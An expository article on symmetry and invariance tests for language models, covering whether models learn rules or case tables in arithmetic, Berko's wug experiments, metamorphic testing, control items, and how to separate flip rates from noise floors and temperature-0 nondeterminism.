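# Symmetry tests: has a model learned a rule or a table of cases?

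## Rules, tables of cases and the tests that try to tell them apart

In a symmetry test, researchers ask a language model one question in two forms. The two forms must have the same answer, or answers that differ in a known way. Researchers run these tests on arithmetic, moral judgment and models' preferences, often to find out whether a model has learned a general rule or stored many separate cases.

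A symmetry test needs at least two questions. Suppose a model answers 4 when asked for 3+1, but 5 when asked for 1+3. The second answer is wrong, and the pair also shows that whatever produced the 4 did not carry over to the same numbers in the other order. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) use this pair as an analogy for moral verdicts that shift with irrelevant details. They take the two answers as enough to expose a fundamental failure in arithmetic, without reading the model's working. How much of that conclusion holds up depends first on what counts as a rule.

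### The basic terms

A *rule* is a procedure that computes the answer from the features that matter, for every valid input. Column addition, for example, uses the digits and their places, and it works on numbers nobody has added before. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, define rules in nearly the same way, as "generalizable algorithms that apply consistently across all valid inputs".

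A *case table* stores input-answer pairs separately, with 3+1 in one entry, 1+3 in another and no link between them. A model can also use the table to answer inputs that aren't in it, based on entries that look similar. This is roughly what *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) calls case-based reasoning. Rule-based reasoning, by contrast, still works when the similar examples are removed from the training data.

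The *transformation* is the change a tester makes to the question, such as swapping the numbers in a sum or renaming the options in a quiz. If f(x) is the model's answer to question x and T is the transformation, *invariance* means that the answer stays the same, so f(T(x)) = f(x). For example, 3+1 and 1+3 both give 4. *Equivariance* means that the answer changes with the question, so f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)), where T′ is the matching change to the answer. For example, a question might ask for the larger number and list 17 as option A and 71 as option B. The right answer is B. If the tester swaps the two numbers, the right answer becomes A, and a model that still answers B has chosen 17.

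The *orbit* of a question is the set of all versions the allowed transformations produce. The orbit of 3+1 under swapping has two members, and the orbit of 2+2 has one. The sum 2+3+5 has six orders, and a quiz question with four options has 24 arrangements.

Software engineers had tests of this sort before language researchers did. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which presents a testing method called CheckList, adapts two of them from metamorphic testing in software engineering: an invariance test, in which the answer should stay the same when the input changes, and a "directional expectation" test, in which the answer should change in a set way. Neither needs an answer key, because the tester only compares the model's outputs with each other. This is more useful for moral dilemmas, which may have no answer key, than for sums, where any calculator can supply one.

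### Ten thousand sums, or 5,050

If A and B are whole numbers from 0 to 99, there are 100 choices for each and 10,000 ordered sums A+B. A hundred of these are doubles, such as 27+27, which stay the same after a swap. The other 9,900 form 4,950 pairs, each made up of a sum and its swapped version. If order doesn't matter, 4,950 + 100 = 5,050 different sums remain, one for each orbit.

An addition table with 10,000 entries stores 27+35 and 35+27 separately, so a bad or missing training example can make the first answer wrong without affecting the second. A procedure that treats both numbers alike must give the same answer for both orders, unless there is an error in carrying it out. For example, if the procedure starts by putting the larger number first, the remaining steps receive the same input in both cases.

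A procedure can pass the swap test, which checks whether a+b and b+a get the same answer, even when its answers are wrong. For example, a procedure that adds column by column but forgets to carry from the ones column gives 52 for both 27+35 and 35+27. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 55 add up to 9 or less and need no carry, so this procedure gets 5,500 of the 10,000 sums right and 4,500 wrong, but it passes every swap test. Many tables also pass. A table with one entry per unordered pair can't fail, and neither can a full table of 10,000 entries with no mistakes.

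If a model gives different answers to a sum when the numbers are reordered, at least one answer is wrong, because a sum has only one right answer. The test misses many other errors, since a model can give the same wrong answer in both orders. When the answers do differ, that gives a hint about where the error came from, because some part of the process depended on the order of the numbers.

### The inference and its hidden premises

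In its simple form the argument runs like this:

1. If a model follows the rule for addition, its answers do not depend on the order of the numbers.
2. Its answers do depend on the order.
3. Therefore it does not follow the rule.

Yan and colleagues published a version of this argument. They say that any system that genuinely implements the addition algorithm must respect commutativity (A+B = B+A) for every pair of numbers, and that systematic violations are "direct evidence against true rule grasp". The logic is fine as far as it goes, but it depends on some premises that the three lines leave out.

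One premise of a symmetry test is that the symmetry really holds. It does for ordinary addition, but in many programming languages the plus sign also joins pieces of text, so that "3"+"1" gives 31 and "1"+"3" gives 13. A model trained on a lot of code has been trained on both uses. The premise is much less reliable outside arithmetic, because telling a story in a different order may change it slightly.

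The test also assumes that the model understood the question. If 1+3 appears in a list of product codes and the model treats it as a code, its reply is little evidence of how it handles addition.

The premise that causes the most trouble is that the answer was not a slip. People who know column addition still forget to carry now and then. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a similar pattern in language models. Several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were asked to add pairs of random numbers from 1 to 100 digits long and to write just the answer. A large share of the mistakes were "close carries", in which the model carried a one when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when it added up to 10. These mistakes largely fit a pattern in which each close carry has the same independent chance p of going wrong, so that a sum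 with n close carries comes out right with probability (1−p)ⁿ.

That formula implies that a model assumed to follow the rule every time can still often break the symmetry in the swap test. In random numbers, about 19 columns in 100 add up to 9 or 10, so a 100-digit sum contains around 19 close carries. If p is 1%, the model gets about 83% of such sums right. If it is given each sum in both orders and its slips are independent, exactly one of the two answers will be right in about 29% of the pairs.

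Errors that are independent between columns could still recur whenever someone asks for the same sum, in which case they would not be slips. Only repeating the question can show whether they do, which is presumably why the word "systematic" matters so much in the claim by Yan and colleagues.

### Between the rule and the table

Even if all the premises hold and the model did not follow the rule, it does not necessarily have a table of cases, because there are many possibilities between the two.

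Column addition contains a small table. Hu and colleagues point out that adding 42 and 57 by hand requires knowing that 2+7 is 9 and 4+5 is 9, facts they call "unit rules". A table of 100 digit sums, together with a rule for carrying, covers all 10,000 two-digit sums and every longer one. If one entry is damaged, so that 7+8 gives 14 while 8+7 still gives 15, every sum with a 7 above an 8 in the same column is wrong, which makes 199 of the 10,000. A swap test would then find many violations in a system that carries flawlessly. One damaged entry in a full table of the 10,000 sums would spoil only one sum, so the pattern of violations is more informative than their number.

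Hu and colleagues count reasoning as rule-based if the unit rules it requires are finite in number and easy for a training set of reasonable size to cover. This criterion works for numbers of any length. It works less well on a small range of inputs, such as sums from 0 to 99, where a training set could also easily cover the complete table, so a rule is harder to distinguish from a good enough table.

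Other mixtures of rule and table are possible. *Learning to Execute* (2014), an early attempt to train a neural network to predict the output of short programs, describes two ways a network could get addition mostly right. It could add digit by digit and ignore carries, or it could memorize every two-digit sum and split longer numbers into two-digit blocks. The paper leaves open how much its own network relied on memorization.

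In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four language models and found what they call a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial shortcuts that each respond to some numerical pattern. For 226−68, one shortcut responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes all the answers in that range a little more likely. Others respond to other patterns, and their combined effect favours 158. The researchers conclude that this is neither a robust algorithm nor memorization. Their finding also complicates the simple inference from a broken symmetry to a table of cases. A shortcut tied to the first number need not have a counterpart for the second, so such a model could break the symmetry without having a separate entry for either sum.

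A model can also learn a rule and memorize a false entry that contradicts it. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes training language models on data containing a small number of wrong answers. A model that has perfectly memorized the false equation 42+58=137 still answers 87+19 correctly. Models also continue to compute the correct answers to the corrupted problems internally, even after they have learned to output the wrong ones. Suppose a swap test used 42+58, and the model answered 137 but got 58+42 right. A tester who concluded from the mismatch that the model had no rule would be wrong, because the model uses the rule nearly everywhere else.

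Generalizing by similarity to stored words can also look like following a rule. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-J, a model with public training data, preferred *-ness* or *-ity* when turning invented adjectives such as "friquish" and "cormasive" into nouns. They compared its choices with those of two kinds of simpler program trained on the same data, one that used rules and one that used similarity to stored words. Both kinds matched GPT-J equally well on adjectives with the regular endings, *-able* and *-ish*. On the irregular ending *-ous*, the best similarity program agreed with GPT-J on 70.3% of the words and the best rule program on 65.7%. On *-ive*, also irregular, the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

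The margins are modest, but the point about regular cases doesn't depend on them. When a pattern has no exceptions, rules and analogies predict the same behavior, so rule-like behavior is no evidence of a rule. Addition is one such pattern. German articles are messier, since *der* marks masculine subjects but also feminine nouns in other grammatical cases. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) reports that models choose the article partly through memorized associations with particular nouns and contexts, not strictly by abstract grammatical rules.

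It therefore seems better to treat rule and table as two ends of a range, along which a network can move during training. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, tracked small networks learning modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The networks first memorized the training examples. Then their violations of commutativity and associativity shrank, and around the same time they began to solve problems they had not seen. Across 20 runs per task, those whose violations fell below a characteristic level reliably reached perfect accuracy on new problems.

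Part of this is true by definition, since a network that gets every sum right must give the same answer to x+y and y+x. Pushing networks toward the symmetry also made them generalize sooner, which is a more telling result. A network halfway through that process can't be cleanly classified as having learned either a rule or a table.

### Berko's invented words

The question is older than language models. In the 1950s, the psycholinguist Jean Berko asked whether young children had a rule for English plurals or just a list of them. A child who says "witches" may have memorized the word, so in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958) Berko used invented words that no child could have heard. She showed children aged four to seven a drawing of a birdlike creature and told them it was a wug. Then she showed them two and had them finish a sentence that needed the plural.

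In Berko's test, 91% of the children gave "wugs" as the plural of the invented word "wug", which a memorized list of plurals can't explain. But Berko also tested the real word "glass" and "tass", an invented word built to match it. The children gave the correct plural of "glass" 91% of the time, but only 36% did so for "tass" and 28% for "niz", another invented word. Most of the wrong answers were the unchanged word, and 62% of the children said "two tass" quite confidently.

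Berko reports that every child understood the task, and the errors were orderly, so neither misunderstanding nor carelessness explains them. Her explanation was that the children knew "glasses" as a separate word and otherwise followed a simpler rule than adults do: add an *s* or *z* sound, unless the word already ends in a hissing sound, in which case add nothing. A tester might have concluded that children learn lists after trying only "glass" and "tass", or that they have the adult rule after trying only "wug".

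Later researchers questioned whether even the "wug" result shows a rule. Berent, Dupuis and Brentari point out in *Phonological reduplication in sign language* (2014) that generalizing to new words does not by itself demonstrate a rule, because networks without rules generalize too. On their account, a rule is distinctive because it applies to every member of a class alike, however little a new member resembles the familiar ones. A network without rules that has learned doubled syllables from "papa" and "mama" may extend the pattern to "baba", which also starts with a lip sound, but fail on "gaga".

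Blything, Ambridge and Lieven (2018), in *Children's Acquisition of the English Past‐Tense*, looked for that dependence on similarity in 72 children aged three to ten. The children heard 40 invented verbs and had to put them into the past tense. The more a verb resembled existing regular verbs, the more likely they were to give it a regular ending. A rule that adds *-ed* to any verb equally does not predict this. Defenders of the rule can reply that people also store some regular forms, but Blything and colleagues think this saves the theory only by making it indistinguishable from pure analogy.

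Inconsistency has never settled whether children have learned a rule, either. Meylan, Levy and Bergelson note in *Children's Expressive and Receptive Knowledge of the English Regular Plural* that children form plurals of new words well before age two, yet use the plural inconsistently with words they already know.

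## Choosing a change that should leave the answer alone

Berko could compare "tass" with "glass" because English forms both plurals the same way. Every symmetry test depends on a claim like this. If the claim is false, a model that breaks the supposed symmetry may be right.

Software testers had to work out when a change to the input should leave the answer alone. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposes a way to test programs whose output is hard to check, such as one that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network, by building new tests from answers the program has already given. If the program reports a shortest distance p from x to y, the tester runs it from y to x and expects p again. The tester can also pick a point on the reported route and check that the distances from x to that point and from that point to y add up to p. In the paper's example,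 a faulty program gives a plausible distance of 34, and the new tests expose the fault.

Chen and colleagues state that the reversed test requires every connection to run both ways. In a city with one-way streets, the trip back may be longer, so a program that reports a different distance may be correct. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also require the relation between the answers to be a necessary property, one that every correct system satisfies. They say this strict standard is difficult to meet in ordinary language, where a relation that is too weak misses failures and one that is too strong raises false alarms.

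### Proof, convention and opinion

The safest symmetries are provable. For example, addition is commutative, and a route over two-way roads has the same length in both directions. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, use the identity x² = (−x)². A tester can produce −x exactly and compare the two squares exactly, so if they differ, the program is wrong. Cho et al. say the relation is more of a guideline for changes to ordinary text.

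Other symmetries hold by convention. The letters on quiz options and the names of variables are arbitrary, so a model's answer shouldn't depend on them. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fatemi and colleagues kept the model, the task and a network of connected points the same and changed only the text format that described the network. Accuracy changed by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. Some relabelings do affect meaning, though. "None of the above" makes no sense at the top of a list, and renaming the variable "price" to "weight" may change what the question means.

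With dilemmas and choices, the symmetry is often a claim about how people ought to reason. In a well-known problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and a program can be described as saving 200 of them or as letting 400 die. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who made the problem famous, held that an "essential condition" of any normative theory of choice is that such redescriptions make no difference. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* quotes them and rejects the condition as a general norm. A tester who scores a changed answer to a reframed dilemma as an error sides with Tversky and Kahneman. The change still shows that the model's answer depends on the wording, whether or not that is a mistake.

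In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. Using a policy they developed with domain experts, they labeled each pair "invariant" if both prompts should get the same response, "dependent" if the response requires the demographic information, and "agnostic" if either would be acceptable. They concede that the labels encode "contestable normative claims", and they plan to release the pairs without their scoring rubrics. A label like "agnostic" seems useful for other datasets too, because it lets a tester keep a disputed pair without counting a changed answer as a failure.

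### Extra work and extra information

Even a provable symmetry can make a poor test if the new version is harder. Replacing the digits in a sum with letters adds a decoding step, so a model that adds correctly could still fail. Rare words and tangled sentences also make a question harder to read. The same problem may partly explain the effect of network formats that Rezaee describes. If a text lists each person's friends on one line, counting Anna's friends is easy. If it lists the friendships as separate pairs, the reader has to search the whole text for Anna, even though the information is the same. A tester who can't avoid the extra step can test it separately, for example by asking the model only to decode the letters.

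Extra information is harder to spot, because it can come from the choice of words. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that two descriptions must be *information equivalent* as well as logically equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which description the speaker chose. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss ground beef described as "75% lean" or "25% fat". The descriptions are logically equivalent, but "75% lean" may suggest that beef is usually less lean than this, and "25% fat" that it is usually less fatty. A shopper who prefers the "lean" beef may be responding sensibly to that hint.

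The disease problem has a related flaw. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* points out that "200 people are saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, while the risky option states both of its possible outcomes. Adding "and 400 people not saved" radically changes the framing effect. Moving a story from the first to the third person can also add information, because readers may judge the narrator differently.

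Whether a change adds information also depends on how precise the answer has to be. Zheng and colleagues suggest replacing "The movie is good" with "The movie is excellent" in a test where the model labels reviews positive, neutral or negative. Both reviews are positive, so the label should stay the same. But if the model scores how positive a review is, "excellent" should arguably score higher. Cho and colleagues make this point about "great" and "superb".

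Another popular change is to add an apparently irrelevant sentence. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports that, when models had to infer a person's gender, adding even minimal context that was uninformative in theory changed the answers of every model tested. In 19–52% of template pairs, the dependence on context was irreducible. How serious a failure this is depends on whether the context really was uninformative. Readers tend to assume that a sentence is there for a reason, and a model trained on human writing might well do the same.

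### Questions whose answer has to change

A model that answers "yes" to everything passes every invariance test. Testers therefore need *control items*, changed questions whose right answer does change.

*Beyond Accuracy*, the paper that introduced CheckList, shows how much an invariance test can miss on its own. It tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on deciding whether two questions from Quora were duplicates. Swapping the order of the questions changed only 4.4% of BERT's answers and 2.2% of RoBERTa's. But when one question asked about the present and the other about the past, as in "Is Jordan Perry an advisor?" and "Did Jordan Perry use to be an advisor?", BERT wrongly called them duplicates in 61.8% of cases and RoBERTa in 96.8%.

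*Beyond Accuracy* calls simple questions with known answers "minimum functionality tests", and combines them with invariance and directional tests in a grid that covers abilities such as handling negation or time. Some of its items make the same edit both where it changes the meaning and where it doesn't. Swapping the names changes the meaning of "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" but not of "Is Nicole related to Heather?" Such pairs are about the best control items available, because the two edits look alike and differ only in their effect on meaning.

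The same year, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed adding such controls to existing benchmarks. In a *contrast set*, an expert makes small edits to a test question, usually so that the right answer changes. For example, "They demanded talks with local US commanders" became "They demanded talks with great urgency". In the original, "with" belongs to "talks", and in the edited version it belongs to "demanded". A model counts as consistent on a set only if it answers every version correctly, and a program for analyzing sentence structure was consistent on 17.3% of 150 such sets. Since each sentence had just two reasonable readings, Gardner and colleagues concluded that the program could almost never change its reading to fit the words after "with". An invariance test would have given the program credit for keeping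 the same reading.

Edited questions might be harder, so Gardner and colleagues also answered some themselves, with nobody answering edits they had written. On four datasets, the researchers' scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points from the original questions to the edited ones. The models' scores fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points on ten datasets. Extra difficulty may account for some of the models' drop, but probably not most of it.

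A good control item differs only subtly from the original. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) tested whether models still accept true theorems after a rewording. A model could pass this test by answering TRUE every time, so they wrote a false partner for each of 50 theorems by making one small edit, such as dropping a condition or moving a boundary by one. When true and false statements count equally, a model that always answers TRUE scores 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.3%, so neither was agreeing with everything.

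Fairness tests need controls too. A model that ignores race and gender in every question will do well on a test of equal treatment, but it will be wrong about the US military draft, which applies only to men. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,000 questions to check whether models treat groups differently when they should. They tested ten models and found that existing methods of reducing bias may lower models' scores on this measure.

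### Balancing the options and checking the items

Models often favor an option because of its position or label. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then reversed the order of the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B gave consistent answers only 28% of the time on one questionnaire, and Qwen 2.5 7B only 19% of the time on another. Changing the punctuation at the end of a question had far less effect, and most models averaged at least 75% consistency. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) had models hint at a hidden pair of concepts by picking one option from a menu. When the options had labels, the models' choices agreed across reorderings no more often than chance in each of the 32 combinations of model, menu and labels.

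If the cautious option always comes first, a model that favors the first position will look cautious. Showing each option equally often in each position and under each label prevents this. With four options, four of the 24 possible orders are enough, because the rotations ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put every option in every position once. If the labels stay attached to the positions, the rotations balance the labels too, but the tester can't tell whether the model was responding to position or label.

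Someone also has to read the altered questions. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three models, using 36 kinds of change, and found violations in 18% of the tests. When they checked 967 violations by hand, only 62% were real faults. That suggests a real fault rate of roughly 11%, though the estimate is imprecise because the sample deliberately gave rare and common kinds of violation equal weight. The most common cause of false alarms was the altered input. For example, one automatic misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile.

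Repeating the tests doesn't get rid of these bad questions. Cho and colleagues ran the failed tests ten times in all, and 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad question failed every time, compared with 21% of the real faults. Because the flaw in a bad question is present on every run, a tester who keeps only repeatable violations may end up with a larger share of bad questions than before.

The problem has grown as testers have handed the rewording to language models. Thomas and Thomas had GPT-4o reword theorems and then audited 15 items in which it had rephrased the logical connective. Seven were wrong because GPT-4o had written "if and only if" where the theorem held in only one direction. The answer key therefore counted the correct answer, FALSE, as an error. Thomas and Thomas also found a faulty paraphrase in 4 of 129 groups of questions in MathCheck, a published benchmark. Removing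 those four groups moved GPT-4o from second place to last among the four models they compared, because its answers had matched the faulty key.

They found these errors by flagging any rewording that most models got wrong after getting the original right. This costs less than $10, but a weakness that all the models share would also cause a valid rewording to be flagged, so a person still has to read the flagged items. The method also misses a bad rewording whose correct answer happens to match the key. Human checking has limits too, since the two people who annotated a sample of the rewordings agreed only moderately before they discussed the disputed cases.

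### One question from start to finish

A small version of the shortest-route problem shows how these choices fit together. Four two-way roads connect towns A, B, C and D. A–B is 2 km long, B–D is 6 km, A–C is 5 km and C–D is 4 km. How long is the shortest route from A to D? The route through B is 8 km and the route through C is 9 km, so the answer is 8 km.

The tester makes three changes that should leave the answer alone:

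- **Swap:** ask for the route from D to A.
- **Rename:** call the towns R, K, T and M.
- **Relist:** give the two roads through C before the two through B.

The swap is provably valid because every route has the same length in both directions, and the relisting is provably valid because the roads are the same. The renaming is valid by convention, but the choice of names matters. Calling the towns Leeds and York would add information, because a model may know the real distance between them. Long invented names would make the question harder to read.

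For the control item, the tester shortens A–C from 5 km to 3 km. The route through C is now 7 km, so the answer changes from 8 to 7.

Before running anything, the tester writes down what each hypothesis predicts:

| How the model gets its answer | Original | Swap | Rename | Relist | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: compare all routes | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Case table, exact matches only | 8 | a guess | a guess | a guess | a guess |
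| Case table extended to similar questions | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Shortcut: always take the shortest next road | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Shortcut: add the first two roads listed | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

The extended case table passes all three invariance tests and fails only the control item. The shortcut that adds the first two roads answers the original question correctly because the shorter route is listed first, so a full test should list the longer route first in half of its questions.

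The shortest-next-road shortcut is easy to mistake for memorization, although it stores no cases. Starting from A, it takes the 2 km road to B and finds the best route, but from D it takes the 4 km road to C and ends up with a 9 km route, which is longer than necessary.

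## Counting violations and separating them from random variation

The predictions for the route from A to D assumed that a model always gives the same answer to the same question, but many models don't. A model that answers 8 km to the original question and 9 km after the swap might also have answered 9 km if the tester had asked the original again. Before attributing the difference to the swap, the tester has to find out how often the answer changes when the same question is repeated.

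### The flip rate

The *flip rate* is the share of question pairs on which the answer changes when it should not. If 40 of 200 pairs flip, the flip rate is 20%. When two options are swapped, a model that picks option A both times has flipped, because A now labels a different answer. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) calculates a separate flip rate for each strength of edit, from light to heavy.

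Much of the data on flips comes from LLM judges, language models that researchers use to decide which of two texts is better. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, showed four judges pairs of summaries of Guardian science articles, each pair in both orders. With 1,200 pairs per judge, flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, and depended partly on whether the article came before or after the summaries.

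A flip rate means little alone, partly because it doesn't show how much harm the flips do. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers under the same kind of altered prompt, but accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen and 8 for GPT. The paper's explanation is that Qwen more often switched from one wrong label to another. Qwen may also have corrected more of its mistakes, which would offset new mistakes in the accuracy figure but still count as flips.

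The bigger problem is that some of the flips would have happened anyway.

### The noise floor

The *noise floor* is the rate at which a model disagrees with itself when asked the identical question again. Suppose it gives answer k with probability p_k, and that two attempts are independent. The chance that both attempts give answer k is p_k × p_k, so the chance that they agree on any answer is the sum of these squares. The rest of the time they disagree:

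noise floor = 1 − Σ p_k²

If a model chooses one option 90% of the time and the other 10%, two of its answers to the same question agree with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so they differ 18% of the time. Even a swap that had no effect would produce a flip rate of 18% on such questions.

The floor, the violation rate that random variation alone would produce, is highest when all the answers are equally likely. It is then 50% with two possible answers and about 67% with three. Occasionally this limit is enough to rule out noise as the whole explanation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs when the two answers were swapped, which is above the limit even if the judge could also declare a tie. The other two models in the comparison, at 25.3% and 44.4%, are below the limit, so ruling out noise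 as the whole explanation for them requires measuring their floors.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for that question. The rate varied widely between questions, with a median of 4% for one model and 6% for the other, and a maximum of 56% for the least stable question. The order of the two answers varied at random between trials, so some of the disagreement may be position bias rather than noise.

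Yagubyan also calls this figure a flip rate, but it is one minus the share of the most common verdict. A 90/10 split therefore counts as 10%, although two verdicts drawn from that split disagree 18% of the time. Subtracting this figure from an ordinary flip rate attributes too many flips to the transformation. Researchers have also measured a noise floor for moral verdicts.

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), which studies systems that feed a model's output back into it, uses a sensible basic design. It runs the system twice without any change to get the floor, runs it once with the change, and subtracts the floor from the rate of switching. Even when the definitions match, this subtraction is complicated because a transformation can change how strongly a model favors one answer, which gives the two versions of a question different floors.

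Suppose rewording a dilemma lowers the probability of "report the colleague" from 90% to 70%. If p_k and q_k are the probabilities of each answer before and after the rewording, the expected flip rate is 1 − Σ p_k q_k, which is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 34%. The floor is 18% for the original and 42% for the reworded version. A tester who measured only the original's floor would attribute 34% − 18% = 16 points of extra flips to the rewording. If the 70% version were the original instead, the tester would get 34% − 42% = −8 points, as if the rewording had made the model more consistent.

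The average of the two floors, 30% in this example, is a better baseline. The flip rate exceeds it by ½ Σ (p_k − q_k)², which is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Here, a 20-point change in the model's choice probabilities adds only 4 points to the flip rate, so flip rates are a rather insensitive way to detect such changes.

### The same formula for right and wrong answers

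For sums and other questions with an answer key, the tester can sort every answer into right or wrong. If a model is right with probability a, and its errors on the two versions are independent, the share of pairs with exactly one right answer is

a(1 − a) + (1 − a)a = 2a(1 − a)

If errors are independent, a model with accuracy p gets exactly one answer in a pair right with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32% at 80% accuracy and 9.5% at 95%. The same formula gave the 29% of mismatched pairs for a model that follows the rules of column addition but makes errors on some carries. The total flip rate can be higher, because two wrong answers may also differ from each other.

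The simple formula gives too high a baseline when a varies between questions, as it usually does. Suppose a model is always right on half of a set of sums and right 60% of the time on each of the others. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the formula predicts mismatches 32% of the time. The easy sums never produce a mismatch and the hard ones produce one 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, so the true average is 24%. If the model were always right on 80% of the sums and always wrong on the rest, the baseline would be zero at the same accuracy.

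Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains this with a standard result called the law of total variance. The variance of a right-or-wrong score is a(1 − a), where a is now the overall accuracy. It splits into the variance between questions, because some are harder than others, and the average variance within a question, because the model's answers to it vary. Only the part within questions makes a model disagree with itself. The correct baseline is therefore

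2 × [a(1 − a) − variance of accuracy between questions]

In the example, accuracies of 100% and 60% have a variance of 0.04, and 2 × (0.16 − 0.04) = 24%.

How much this matters depends on the questions, but Wang's data suggest a rule of thumb. Across many benchmarks, the accuracies on individual questions fit a U-shaped curve well, with many questions near 0% or 100% and fewer in between. Wang uses a beta distribution with parameters a and 1 − a, for which exactly half of the variance lies between questions. The baseline is then a(1 − a), half of what the simple formula gives, so it is 16% for a model with 80% accuracy.

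This error can lead a tester to miss a real violation. If a model with 80% accuracy gives exactly one right answer on 25% of swapped pairs, a tester who expects 32% will see nothing unusual. Against a baseline of 16%, the same result suggests that the order of the numbers matters. The tester can't determine the right baseline from overall accuracy alone, so it is safer to repeat the questions.

### Asking many times

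A *persistent violation* recurs when the model answers both versions many times. If a model chooses "report" in all ten answers to one wording and in none of ten to the other, the wording clearly caused the difference. If it chooses "report" six times for one wording and five for the other, the difference is probably noise.

Asking each version even a few times greatly reduces the number of violations caused by chance. Suppose a tester asks each version five times and counts a violation only if the model gives the same answer all five times to one version and the opposite answer all five times to the other. A model that picks at random between two options would meet this condition on about one question in 512, compared with half of all questions if the tester asked each version once. In a set of 200 dilemmas, noise would produce fewer than one such violation on average. However, the strict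 rule misses many real effects. If the rewording reduced the probability of "report" from 90% to 10%, the rule would detect the change only about 35% of the time.

Comparing majority answers is more forgiving. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 trials matched the majority of all 50 trials with 95% probability on average, and the least stable questions needed 15. But a majority vote doesn't show the size of a change. A fall from 95% to 55% leaves the majority the same, while a fall from 51% to 49% reverses it, so it is better to report the estimated probabilities. For free-text answers, which are harder to tally, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compares the distributions of responses before and after a change, and gives the size of the shift and the probability of seeing one that large by chance. Averaging the answers into a single score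 before testing can cause other errors, particularly with preferences.

Wang points out that repeating each question and averaging the answers reduces the noise from variation in a model's answers, but not the uncertainty from having chosen one set of questions instead of another. A tester who asks a model about ten dilemmas 100 times each learns a great deal about those ten dilemmas but much less about dilemmas in general.

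### What temperature 0 removes

Many testers try to avoid the problem by setting the *temperature* to 0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token (a word or piece of a word). At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same question always gets the same answer.

In practice, a model often gives different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), gave a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

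The responses varied because the server processes each request in a batch with other people's, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round their results, (a+b)+c can differ slightly from a+(b+c), and occasionally the difference is enough to change which token is most probable. When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant calculations with versions that don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. If a tester doesn't control the server, it seems wise to mix the two versions of each question in random order, so that busy and quiet periods affect both equally.

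The Feynman responses also show that the noise floor depends on what counts as the same answer. The most common response appeared only 78 times, so two complete texts drawn at random would differ more than 92% of the time. The stated birthplace differs in about 1.6% of pairs, and a grader who accepts both birthplaces as correct would find no disagreement.

For short answers, random variation at temperature 0 is usually small. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that it is limited to the few items where a model's top two options are nearly tied. Models that write out long reasoning are less stable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes this to small rounding differences in early tokens, which can grow into different chains of thought. Zarei and colleagues found that temperature 0 did not make their two reasoning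 judges deterministic.

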